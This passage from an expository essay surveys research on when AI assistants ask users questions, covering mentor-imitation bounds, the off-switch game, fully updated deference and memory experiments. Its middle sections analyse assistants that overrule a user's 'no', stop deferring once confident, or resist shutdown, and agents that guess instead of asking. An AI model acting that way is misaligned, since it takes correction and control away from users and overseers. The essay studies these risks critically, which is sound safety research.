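Some of the questions come later. Client 1 is supposed to appear in a quarter of the steps, and clients 2 and 3 in a sixteenth each. The paper maps the questions in one run and lists the assistant's beliefs after its first 1,000 steps. Readers can also work out from those beliefs how often the mentor had answered for each client.

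| | Answers from the mentor | Chance of the second-likeliest value, for the least certain feature |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | at least 78 | 1 in 18 trillion |
| Client 2 | 44 | 1 in 260,000 |
| Client 3 | 18 | 1 in 5 |

The assistant had nearly finished learning client 1's preference, but it still hardly knew whether client 3 usually wanted vegetarian options. Client 3 seems to have come up less often in this run than the stated odds suggest.

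A rough calculation explains the total. The designers set α to 10⁻¹⁴, so a wrong value drops out only when it is about 10¹⁴ times less likely than the right one. To reach that point, the odds in favor of the right value must double about 46.5 times. When the choice is between 1/3 and 2/3, on average two of every three answers double the odds and the other halves them, for a net gain of one doubling. Settling a client therefore takes about 140 answers, and settling three takes about 420, not far from the 487 in the simulation.

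The assistant can collect those 140 answers only when the client appears. That takes at least 560 steps for a client who appears every fourth step, and at least 140,000 for one who appears once in 1,000 steps. At the end of the 32,768 steps, the assistant would still be asking about almost every request from the second client, even if its overall consultation rate were low.

Many of these answers are needed because α is set so cautiously. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most about 5 in a billion. Raising α to 10⁻⁸ would reduce the answers per client from about 140 to about 80, and the chance of dropping the true model would be at most about 0.5%.

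The theorem's bound is too loose to be useful here. If all 531,441 models start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and w disappointing and don't know whether anyone can improve it. They suggest that asking several questions in a row at the start would often help. If half the models confidently expect one action and half another, a single answer nearly doubles the weight on the true model. Asking would help much less if one wrong model differs from the true one only at the first step, another only at the second, and so on.

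### A falling rate and a growing total

The expected number of questions can grow without limit even if the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. Suppose the probability of asking at step t is 1/√t. The cubes never add up to more than about 2.6, so this satisfies the theorem. But the expected number of questions after T steps is about 2√T, which has no upper limit as T grows.

| Steps so far | Chance of asking now | Expected questions so far |
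|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 19 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,999 |

This still counts as front-loaded because the rate falls towards zero. With a steady workload, the sales manager gets fewer questions each month. But if the workload doubles every month, she gets about 40% more questions each month.

The theorem also allows slower declines than this one. It guarantees only that the total number of questions grows no faster than T to the power 2/3, so a thousand times as many steps could bring a hundred times as many questions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove an even weaker guarantee for an earlier design, an agent that pursues rewards, judges each plan by the worst case among its plausible models of the world, and sometimes defers to a mentor. They show that the probability of deferring goes to zero, but give no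 bound on how long that takes. A probability of 1/ln t would meet this guarantee and still be about 7% after a million steps.

Other theorists do bound the total number of questions. Li, Littman and Walsh, in *Knows What It Knows*, set up a framework in which a learner must either predict accurately or say "I don't know", and they look for problems in which the number of "I don't know" answers is limited. Hanneke, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning*, apply a similar standard to actions, with a learner that asks an expert unless it is certain which action is best. They prove that the smallest possible number of questions depends on the eluder dimension of the set of rules the expert might be following. Roughly, this is the length of the longest series of situations in which the expert's answer to each one can't be worked out from the earlier answers.

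The eluder dimension can be large even for a simple preference. Suppose we divide the sales manager's price range into 100 steps of $4, and hotels come up in order of price, cheapest first. Each time she accepts one, the assistant still can't be sure she'll accept the next. If it never guesses and asks only about the current hotel, it may have to ask 100 times. If it had asked about hypothetical prices in its first week, seven questions would have been enough.

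### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem about the imitator requires the mentor to follow a single rule throughout. That rule can be partly random and depend on everything that has happened so far, so it could include a switch from late flights to early ones after a promotion. But it can't include preference drift that none of the assistant's models covers.

The true rule also has to be on the assistant's list from the beginning. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. Suppose the sales manager picks her hotel partly by how close it is to her sister's apartment, and no model on the list includes that distance. The remaining models may still come to agree, and the assistant would then stop asking and keep booking the wrong hotels.

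A longer list makes this less likely but weakens the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues consider a list of every program that runs fast enough, and halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If describing the mentor takes 100 bits, the true model starts with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Since α has to be smaller still, the bound on the sum of cubes exceeds 10¹²⁰. The designer also has to choose α without knowing the true model's weight, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating it.

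The imitator also ignores how much an answer matters. It asks whenever its models disagree, even if the mentor would be equally happy with either restaurant, and a disagreement about something trivial is as likely to prompt a question as an equally large one about something important. An assistant that considered how useful each answer would be could skip many of these questions, but Cohen and colleagues' safety guarantees wouldn't automatically apply to it.

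## Why uncertainty makes an assistant defer, and what happens when the uncertainty is gone

Russell uses an example about booking a hotel room to argue that an assistant unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. That reason weakens as the assistant learns what they want. If it asks fewer questions because it has little left to learn, it may also become less willing to accept correction.

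### Assistance games

Researchers usually study this with a model called an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the model under the older name in its title, often shortened to CIRL. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine starts with a probability for each possibility and learns from what the person does. In this model, the sales manager's assistant has no interests of its own. A hotel worth 30 to her is worth 30 to the assistant, and the assistant's only disadvantage is that it doesn't know the number.

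The original definition of an assistance game keeps the user's tastes fixed, although *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets them change between rounds. Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan for everything it might come to believe. Earlier examples tended to have about ten possible goals at most, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

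### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action that is worth u to a human, who knows u when the robot doesn't. The robot has three possible moves:

1. It acts at once, which is worth u.
2. It announces the action and waits. The human either lets it go ahead, which is worth u, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
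3. It switches itself off, which is worth 0.

Rob's hotel booking is the same game, with a "no" from Alice in place of the switch. If the human always judges correctly, waiting yields u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Compared with the better of the other two moves, the robot gains

Δ = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

This is the value of information from the earlier hotel example, applied to a single yes-or-no question. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, and it shrinks as the robot learns, as Rob's gain from asking did.

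If the robot knows u exactly, it gains nothing by waiting and has no preference between waiting and acting. Any loss from waiting then makes acting the better choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that when communication reduces the payoff at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (a corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off) interprets a failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is a harsh reading for an everyday assistant. It describes a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate, which nobody would want. A robot that does these things without asking could still stop when told to, so asking less doesn't have to mean resisting correction.

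An assistant can know someone's tastes and still not know u, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the person may know facts about the world that the assistant lacks. If the sales manager knows that her client has just moved across town and the assistant doesn't, she will object to a hotel that suits her tastes perfectly, so the assistant would do better to ask.

### When the user answers wrongly

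In the example so far, Alice always judges correctly, but in practice she might misread the message or answer in a hurry. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show how to account for such mistakes whatever the robot believes. They need only the chance that the action is good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and how often the human answers correctly in each case.

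Applied to the hotel, let G be the chance of a good booking times its average benefit, and L the chance of a bad booking times its average harm. With the widest belief, from −40 to 60, G is 0.6 × 30 = 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Booking at once is worth G − L. If Alice answers wrongly with probability e, asking first is worth

(1 − e) · G − e · L

which is better than booking at once only if

e < L / (G + L)

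| Rob's belief | G | L | Error rate at which asking stops paying | The same, if a question costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% | 23% |
| −20 to 40 | 13.33 | 3.33 | 20% | 8% |
| −10 to 30 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 10% | never worth asking |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 0 | 0% | never worth asking |

The more Rob learns, the less human error it should tolerate before it stops deferring. If Alice gets 15% of her answers wrong and asking her has no downside, Rob should defer to her at the first two stages and overrule her at the third, even though her error rate hasn't changed. Once her error rate is above what Rob should tolerate, Rob would book the hotel even if she said no, because it would assume she had made a mistake. Her answer could no longer change what Rob does, so the question fails the test in the first premise.

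The kind of mistake Alice makes also matters. If she only errs by refusing hotels she would have liked, Rob can tolerate her refusing up to 44% of them at the first stage. If she only errs by approving hotels she'll dislike, a free question never leaves Rob worse off than booking at once. If she approves everything unread, asking has the same result as booking at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, also find that a robot has less reason to wait for a human the surer it is and the more error-prone the human is. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Because the car knows that it should drive safely and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is, the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result: when people aren't perfectly rational,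 an agent that acts on the preferences it has inferred can serve them better than one that follows every instruction.

A person may seem to make mistakes because she can't rank her options, such as a quiet hotel far from the client and a noisy one next door. If the assistant makes her choose, she may pick one today and the other next week. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that she will then look irrational to the assistant, which gives it less reason to defer to her. An assistant that lets her answer "I can't say" avoids this.

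*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that people judge long, branching plans less accurately than single actions. An assistant that takes on bigger jobs may therefore trust its user's judgment less, at a time when it has also become more confident in its own.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself.

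Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection to relying on uncertainty:

1. The machine doesn't know which of several goals is the right one, but it believes that people's behavior reflects the right one.
2. If people try to switch it off, it is probably pursuing the wrong goal. Letting them take over may be better than guessing again.
3. If people's behavior is so informative, the machine can also learn from it while it keeps running.
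4. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. If some doubt remains that no evidence can settle, it acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, exactly as if it had one fixed goal.
5. If that goal isn't what people want, they will try to change it, and the machine will have a reason to prevent them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the third step undoes the second. Suppose the machine has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely goals. A compromise would score 50 out of 100 on either goal, while people left to themselves would score 60 on whichever goal is right. If those were the only options, the machine should let people switch it off. But if it stays on, finds out which goal is right, and then pursues it, it might score 90.

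If a machine can predict that it will eventually do better without people, it has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it finishes learning. Asking many questions early on therefore doesn't prove that the machine is safe, since it could ask them and still refuse to let anyone turn it off.

Arbital rejects one way to block the third step, which is to give the machine doubts that it can't resolve by watching people. The machine defers only because it believes that people's choices follow the right goal. If they do, watching those choices will reduce its doubts, and if they don't, it has no reason to defer.

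*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* reaches a similar result with a longer off-switch game of 100 rounds. In the first round, the robot proposes an action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot concludes that the action was bad, but with 99 rounds left, it does better by staying on and proposing something else. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this particular problem because the human can reject one action without ending the robot's work. If she still chooses shutdown, the robot has no reason to resist. The sales manager likewise needs separate ways to say "not that hotel" and "stop booking my travel".

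### Whether it has learned the right thing

A machine that no longer defers is harmless if it has learned what people really want. If their true goal was among the possibilities it started with, and it has interpreted their behavior correctly, it will resist shutdown only when shutdown would leave people worse off by their own standards. It is dangerous if it started with the wrong possibilities or misunderstands how people's behavior reflects what they want. More evidence can then make it more confident without correcting the error.

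This reply narrows the problem but doesn't remove it. Many people who wanted machines to stay correctable wanted a safeguard against the learning going wrong. If deference lasts only when the learning goes right, it can't be that safeguard. It could still help for a time if the machine has a lot left to learn.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays a short debate on this between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organization, MIRI, had raised the objection. Russell answered that the objection depends on the machine being certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He argued that even if they left out the true goal but included one 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit. He also questioned whether the machine could simply stay on and keep watching,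 since it would have a reason to ask about that too if it might use scarce resources or block the train tracks.

Yudkowsky replied that the machine will stop investigating once further evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write down would, by then, have left the machine far from human values. The post suggests that the two men disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

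In small models, an assistant can start out so sure of the wrong goal that the user's move doesn't correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. One shape is an L, and the person wants the other. At the crucial point, a block at the side fits both shapes and a block on top fits only the L, so she puts hers at the side. The robot assumes that she picks at random among the moves that suit her goal. Under that assumption, someone building the L would choose the side half the time and someone building the other shape would always choose it, so her move doubles the odds in favor of the other shape. If the robot began more than two-thirds sure of the L, it still thinks the L is more likely and completes it. Putting the block on top wouldn't have helped her either, because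 that would have confirmed the L.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. With an assistant that understands speech, she could more easily just say "not the L". But that works only if the assistant gives her words enough weight against what it already believes.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives further cases in which a machine with a wrong prior or reward model never converges on the truth and may ignore shutdown commands. One safeguard it discusses is a burn-in period, after which the machine checks how accurately its model has predicted the actions that people proposed. In one example, the machine repeatedly chooses a harmful action after this period. This is a warning for anyone planning heavy consultation at the start, because a record of accurate predictions would persuade a user to stop checking.

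The sales manager's assistant could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose it assumes that she books the hotels she likes, when she has been booking the cheapest ones because of her company's spending limit. After 50 bookings, it is nearly sure that she likes highway motels. When she finally complains about one, the assistant weighs that one message against 50 bookings and may conclude that she was just having a bad day. The trouble starts when the machine's model of people is wrong. As a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out, people's irrationality does little harm if the machine knows exactly how they are irrational.

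Russell's condition isn't very hard to meet for hotel bookings, because the possible preferences are fairly easy to list and the user can state most of them. The condition becomes harder to meet as the assistant takes on decisions that people struggle to explain.

### An uncertain machine may also refuse

Yudkowsky's objection concerns a machine that has finished learning or expects to. Neth argues that a machine that is still uncertain, and doesn't expect to finish learning, may also refuse to defer. In his variant of the hotel example, Rob believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Here G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so by the formula above, Rob does better by not deferring once Alice's signals are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. They could be wrong because of a bad phone line, a lie, or self-deception about what she wants.

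Suppose 2% of her signals are wrong and she says no. Rob is about 84% sure that she really doesn't want the hotel, but he still does better by booking it. If she doesn't want it, she loses 5 on average, and if she does, she gains 45, so booking is worth about 2.8 on average.

This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information can't hurt, because Rob can learn from Alice's answer without doing what she says, which deferring would require. In this example, Rob is willing to listen but would ignore the answer, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

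We can therefore guarantee that a machine will always defer only if it meets the conditions of Good's theorem and has perfect access to people's preferences. Neth doubts that a machine will have such access, and he also has doubts about the theorem's conditions. Even approximating correct updating is intractable in general, and a machine that allows for errors in its own updating can sometimes have good reason to turn down free information. Weaker assumptions would cover more machines but wouldn't guarantee deference.

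Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule Alice if Rob's initial beliefs were reasonable, since an unreliable "no" shouldn't cancel strong evidence. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's goals correctly. If deference depends on the machine's initial beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth gives the example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Even if Rob were quite confident about the plan, most people would want Rob to ask first.

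An assistant may have a good reason not to ask even a user who makes no mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. If the assistant always waits for approval, a user on version 1.0 should refuse, because code for version 2.0 would crash her computer. But she then also blocks code for version 1.0, which would have worked. The best policy is for the assistant to run some code without asking. The problem might be avoided if the two could communicate more than a yes or no, for example if the assistant could ask which version she has.

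Some researchers have responded by making deference independent of uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate goal that ranks above the task. Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over everything else the robot is doing. *The Veto Variable* mentions Thornley's proposal for an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. These designs aim to make a machine stop when told to, however much it has learned, but they don't require it to keep consulting its user about choices such as hotels.

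### How sure the assistant should be

In the basic off-switch game, an assistant has less reason to consult its user as it becomes more certain of what the user wants. But the user needs to be consulted less only if the assistant's uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that the assistant is wrong about as often as it expects to be.

In a study of the off-switch game, Benavoli and colleagues showed that a robot can fail to defer because it doesn't track its uncertainty about what a human wants. In each of 1,000 simulations, a robot saw 30 noisy choices by a simulated human and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. The study compared four ways of learning from those choices. The robot sometimes deferred when it used any of the three methods that tracked uncertainty. It never deferred when it used the fourth, which kept only a single best estimate, as a standard neural network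 would. It had seen the same 30 choices, so it hadn't learned any more about the human. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because they can express doubt in words, but they can also be more confident than their evidence warrants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. When its designer deliberately made it less certain than the evidence justified, it deferred more but became less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

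The hotel example suggests that overconfidence can cause a larger loss than excess uncertainty. Suppose asking a question loses 2 and Alice answers correctly. The evidence supports a belief from −40 to 60, but Rob has wrongly narrowed it to between −10 and 30. Rob expects the answer to gain only 1.25, less than the 2 lost by asking, so it books without asking. The answer would have gained 8 on average, so Alice loses an average of 6 per booking. If Rob instead holds the wide belief when the evidence supports the narrow one, it asks and loses 2 to gain 1.25, an average net loss of only 0.75.

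Random checks like the ones Christiano proposed could expose an overconfident Rob. With the narrow belief, Rob expects Alice to reject 25% of bookings. If she rejects 40% of the ones he randomly asks her about, he stopped asking too soon.

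## Experiments with assistants that remember their users

If answers carry over to later decisions (the second premise), users should have to repeat themselves less and less to an assistant with a memory. Researchers have tested this by putting the same user and assistant through a series of sessions and counting how often the user has to step in. Most of these experiments count corrections rather than clarifying questions, and most of the users are simulated by language models.

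### Twenty sessions with the same user

*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 simulated users. Each has three fixed preferences about how the assistant should behave, drawn at random from a list of about 20. One user might want bullet points, no pleasantries, and replies of at most three sentences. Each user brings the assistant 20 problems, one per session, from each of five sets covering mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine, for a total of 10,000 sessions per assistant.

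Only the user can see the problem, so the assistant has to ask about it before it can help. Whenever a reply goes against a preference, the user objects and ignores the whole reply until the assistant complies. The researchers count these objections as user effort. An assistant with memory updates its notes on what the user likes after each session and reads them at the start of the next.

| Assistant | Objections per session, without → with memory | Messages per session | Problems solved |
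|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.98 → 1.96 | 15.96 → 14.53 | 41.8% → 46.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.00 → 2.65 | 15.42 → 14.17 | 42.4% → 45.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 → 2.11 | 15.65 → 14.91 | 34.0% → 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to take notes | 2.63 → 1.85 | 15.65 → 14.36 | 34.0% → 36.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.67 → 2.62 | 14.81 → 14.70 | 36.2% → 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to take notes | 2.67 → 2.01 | 14.81 → 14.02 | 36.2% → 39.6% |

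The benefit of memory depends on what the notes contain. Qwen gained almost nothing until the researchers trained it to write better notes. When Llama 3.3 70B used Mem0, an existing memory system, users objected 2.19 times per session instead of 1.96. Mem0 tended to store facts about the problems, while the researchers' own system stored how the user liked to receive answers.

With Llama 3.3 70B, the drop in effort due to memory grew fastest over the first five sessions and leveled off over the last ten. This fits front-loading, but effort levels off well above zero. Mehri and colleagues plot only memory's effect in each session, so the final level has to be estimated. The average of 1.96 objections per session includes the early sessions, when the assistant knew little. If the first five sessions averaged 2.5 objections, the other 15 would average about 1.8.

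Better notes wouldn't eliminate the user's objections. When the researchers gave the assistant the user's three preferences in writing at the start of every session, it still drew about 1.6 objections per session. Its own notes had already closed three-quarters of the gap between knowing none of the preferences and knowing all of them, and it solved the same share of problems with its notes as with the written preferences. Most of the remaining objections therefore arise because the assistant knows what the user wants but doesn't do it. A model that follows instructions better would help with this, but asking more questions wouldn't.

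Memory shortened the sessions by only 1.4 messages. Sessions took 12.4 messages even when the simulated users had no preferences, largely because the assistant had to find out what each new problem was, a step that notes on a user's preferences don't shorten.

Fewer objections don't always mean better help. On the logic problems, the researchers gave the assistant its last three conversations instead of notes. Objections fell to 1.68 per session, from 1.89 with notes, but the assistant solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with 30.3% with notes and 26.7% with no memory.

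### Three sessions with real people

Mehri and colleagues also recruited 19 volunteers with backgrounds in computer science and electrical engineering. Each worked through three sessions in a row with and without assistant memory, once on coding alone and once on a mix of writing, mathematics and coding. The volunteers had to enforce preferences the researchers assigned and could add their own.

| | First session | Third session |
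|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 7.95 messages | 6.26 |
| Coding, without memory | 9.68 | 10.05 |
| Mixed tasks, with memory | 7.68 | 4.68 |
| Mixed tasks, without memory | 8.68 | 7.05 |

In the third mixed session with memory, at least 10 of the 19 participants gave the assistant the top rating for following their preferences, meaning it had followed all of them without a reminder. So some people can stop having to repeat themselves, at least when they have only a couple of assigned preferences and the whole study takes an hour and a half. In the coding sessions, where the researchers assigned more preferences, the typical rating was one step lower, meaning the assistant had followed some of them without a reminder. Participants also said that remembered preferences worked less well than ones they had just restated.

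### Learning from edits

An earlier experiment measured how much the user has to fix. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a user who edits an assistant's summaries and emails. This user's preferences depend on the source of the document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a children's story for news articles, but the assistant doesn't know the source. After a substantial edit, the assistant writes down a guess about the preference behind it and uses that guess for similar documents. Gao and colleagues counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents.

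| | Tokens edited per summary | Tokens edited per email |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| Learning from edits, best version | 165 | 42 |
| Knows the user's preference | 33 | 9 |

The total grew at a steady pace without learning, but with learning it grew more slowly after the first rounds. The share of documents that the user left untouched rose only slightly over the 200 rounds. The user was still correcting the assistant almost as often, but the corrections had become smaller, so the work involved fell much more than the number of corrections.

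The researchers also tried a fully front-loaded method, in which the assistant studied the edits from the first rounds, wrote a single description of the user's taste, and applied it to everything that followed. On summaries, this left the user with 326 tokens to edit per document, more than with no learning. An assistant that kept learning but also wrote a single description did nearly as badly, at 290, so stopping early wasn't the main problem. Both assistants applied what they had learned about one sort of document to all the others, which can be worse than learning nothing.

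In a small check, three people left 60% of the learning assistant's summaries unedited, and 77% of those from an assistant that was given the preference. Here too, some editing remained even when the assistant had the preference.

### Five minutes of questions at the start

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested asking people everything in advance in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, a study of 388 people. In some groups, GPT-4 spent five minutes questioning each person about one of three topics: which news articles they would like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what makes an email address valid. Other groups spent the five minutes writing instructions or, for the news articles, labeling examples. Everyone then judged a set of test cases, and the model tried to predict their judgments from their answers, instructions or labels.

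Open-ended questions led to better predictions than the other methods for articles and email addresses, and did about as well for the bread task. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions, and reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. In the paper's example, a reader describing her own tastes mentions science, but a question about her hobbies reveals that she also reads a lot about tennis.

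This supports the case for front-loading, because the assistant can learn more than its user thinks to volunteer. But if people notice some of their preferences only when something prompts them, the first week's questions will miss whatever nobody thought to bring up. The sales manager may not know that she minds a hotel with no desk until she has stayed in one. The test cases also came straight after the questions and stayed on the same narrow topic, so we can't tell from the experiment how many questions would have been left for later.

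An assistant that asks early can also ask too much. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) describes a web agent that considers both later tasks and the burden on the user when it chooses its questions. It did better overall than an agent that asked nothing. When the researchers made it ignore the burden, it asked 1.79 times as many questions and did slightly better on the tasks, but worse once they counted the burden.

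### What the history doesn't contain

The preferences in Mehri and colleagues' experiment apply in every session, but much of what an assistant needs to know applies only once. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". Past bookings reveal the restaurant but not the time or the number of guests.

Their 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone belonging to one invented user, with a history of 3,051 events. On average, a task omits 1.98 details that the history can settle and 0.89 that only the user knows. An assistant that made perfect use of the history would still have to ask the user for 31% of the missing details. The researchers chose that mix when they designed the tasks, so the 31% isn't an estimate for real life. But any assistant will still have to ask some questions if its user makes plans that her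 past doesn't determine.

With more history, the agents asked fewer questions, and fewer of those were unnecessary, but they didn't get better at asking the necessary ones. Qwen3.8-27B asked about 33.6% of the details that only the user could provide, and this share fell to 21.2% as it was given more of the history. In its reasoning, it often considered asking but then guessed. Even the best agent, Claude Opus 5, asked about only 44% of these details. Some of the decline in questions therefore comes from agents guessing instead of asking.

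When Claude Sonnet 5 was instructed to look for missing information before starting, it asked about 85% of the details that only the user could provide, up from 26%, and completed 54% of the tasks, up from 39%. But with this instruction, more than half of its requests were unnecessary.

### Preferences that users never spell out

Mehri and colleagues' simulated users state a preference as soon as the assistant goes against it. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) made learning harder by having simulated users reveal their preferences only through their reactions, such as by objecting to a reminder they hadn't asked for. The four users, based on characters from television comedies, each went through 99 sessions over four simulated months. Each had preferences on 14 matters, such as how much the assistant should do on its own, with separate settings for work and personal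 life. The researchers then tested whether the assistant chose the right settings.

| Memory | Correct settings |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Searches past conversations (three systems) | 49.9–50.0% |
| Keeps a file of notes | 59.2% |
| Told the right setting | 96–100% |

Some settings changed along the way, but 82% didn't, so an assistant that had learned only the stable ones would have scored at least 82%. The search-based systems failed mostly because a search based on the user's latest message brings up earlier messages on the same subject, and these rarely include complaints about how the assistant behaved. In a sample of cases, the search results contained a relevant preference 7 times out of 334, and the notes file 60 times out of 111.

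Even recent models such as GPT-5.6-Sol sometimes chose the correct setting but didn't follow it. For the five hardest settings, only 60% of replies were satisfactory after a correct choice. Two of these settings concerned how to gather information from the user, and there the assistants mostly asked too little and assumed the rest.

A longer relationship might also make an assistant's notes worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that when a model keeps rewriting its notes, they help at first but later do harm. On 33 tasks that a model could solve without notes, its average accuracy was 58.5% with no notes and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. These notes were about how to do tasks, not about a user's tastes, but Mehri and colleagues' assistants also rewrite their notes after every session, and 20 sessions may be too few for the damage to appear.

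### Simulated users and real ones

Three fixed preferences from a list of 20 are very little to learn. There are at most 1,140 combinations, so about ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers would identify the right one, and the simulated users give more information than a yes or no because they explain each objection. The experiment shows that an assistant can carry a stated preference from one session to the next. It is weak evidence of how long an assistant would take to learn the tastes of a real person, who has many more preferences and mentions few of them. The simulated users could also object more than real people would, since a real person would often accept a useful answer in the wrong format.

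Real people also let mistakes pass. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people help with everyday decisions, with and without clarifying questions. They made some of the answers break a requirement the person had stated. The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied, but people who were asked them also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. These people let errors through more often when the questions had covered that part of the decision. Fewer corrections after a round of questions may therefore mean only that the user is checking less.

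Anthropic's data on Claude Code cover real users with hundreds of sessions, but the breakdown by user experience includes only approvals and interruptions, not the agent's questions. Anthropic also notes that some of the growth in unsupervised sessions may come from users changing a default setting that requires them to approve every action. A direct test of the second premise would count the clarifying questions an assistant asks the same real users over months and check whether its choices were right, but none of these studies does both.

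## Preferences that change

The third premise is that what the assistant has learned stays true. Suppose the sales manager has always flown in the night before a meeting, and the assistant has stopped asking about it. Then she asks for a 6 a.m. flight to Denver on the day of a meeting. Before it books her next trip, the assistant has to decide whether she still prefers to arrive the night before.

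### Four explanations for one message

Her message could mean any of these things:

- Her preference has changed. She has a new baby and wants to sleep at home whenever she can.
- Her preference always depended on the situation. She arrives early for new clients but not for old ones, and this is the first old client the assistant has booked for.
- She had no settled preference. She made up her mind when she saw the two flights side by side, and might have chosen differently on another day.
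- The assistant helped to create the preference. It has listed early flights first for months, and she has grown used to picking them.

If her preference has changed, the assistant should replace its note. If her preference depends on the client, the assistant should keep the note and add an exception. If she decided on the spot, her choice is weak evidence about the next trip. And if she chose the early flight because of how the assistant ordered the list, the assistant would be mistaking the effect of its own ordering for her preference.

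A single message rarely shows whether a preference has changed. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, give the example of an agent that has noted a user's taste for detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, the user seems to want short summaries with no code. They may have moved into management, want brevity only for daily team meetings, or be mocking the last answer. In the researchers' simulated conversations, a memory system that adopts the user's latest statement followed 85.7% of real changes, but it also accepted 41.2% of jokes, typos and weak hints as changes. Their own system, which can narrow an old note, set a claim aside or ask the user, followed 83.5% of the real changes and accepted 8.9% of the false ones.

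An assistant can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong, even if the preference hasn't changed. One that has noted the sales manager's thrift about hotels could easily buy her too little travel insurance. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's traits, such as thrift or impatience, then set tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The traits still affected the settings the models chose for software tools. The rate of worsened settings was 0.38–0.83 with these memories, compared with 0.05–0.12 with neutral ones. The researchers refined the scenarios to provoke the problem, so it is probably rarer in ordinary use.

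### How stable preferences are

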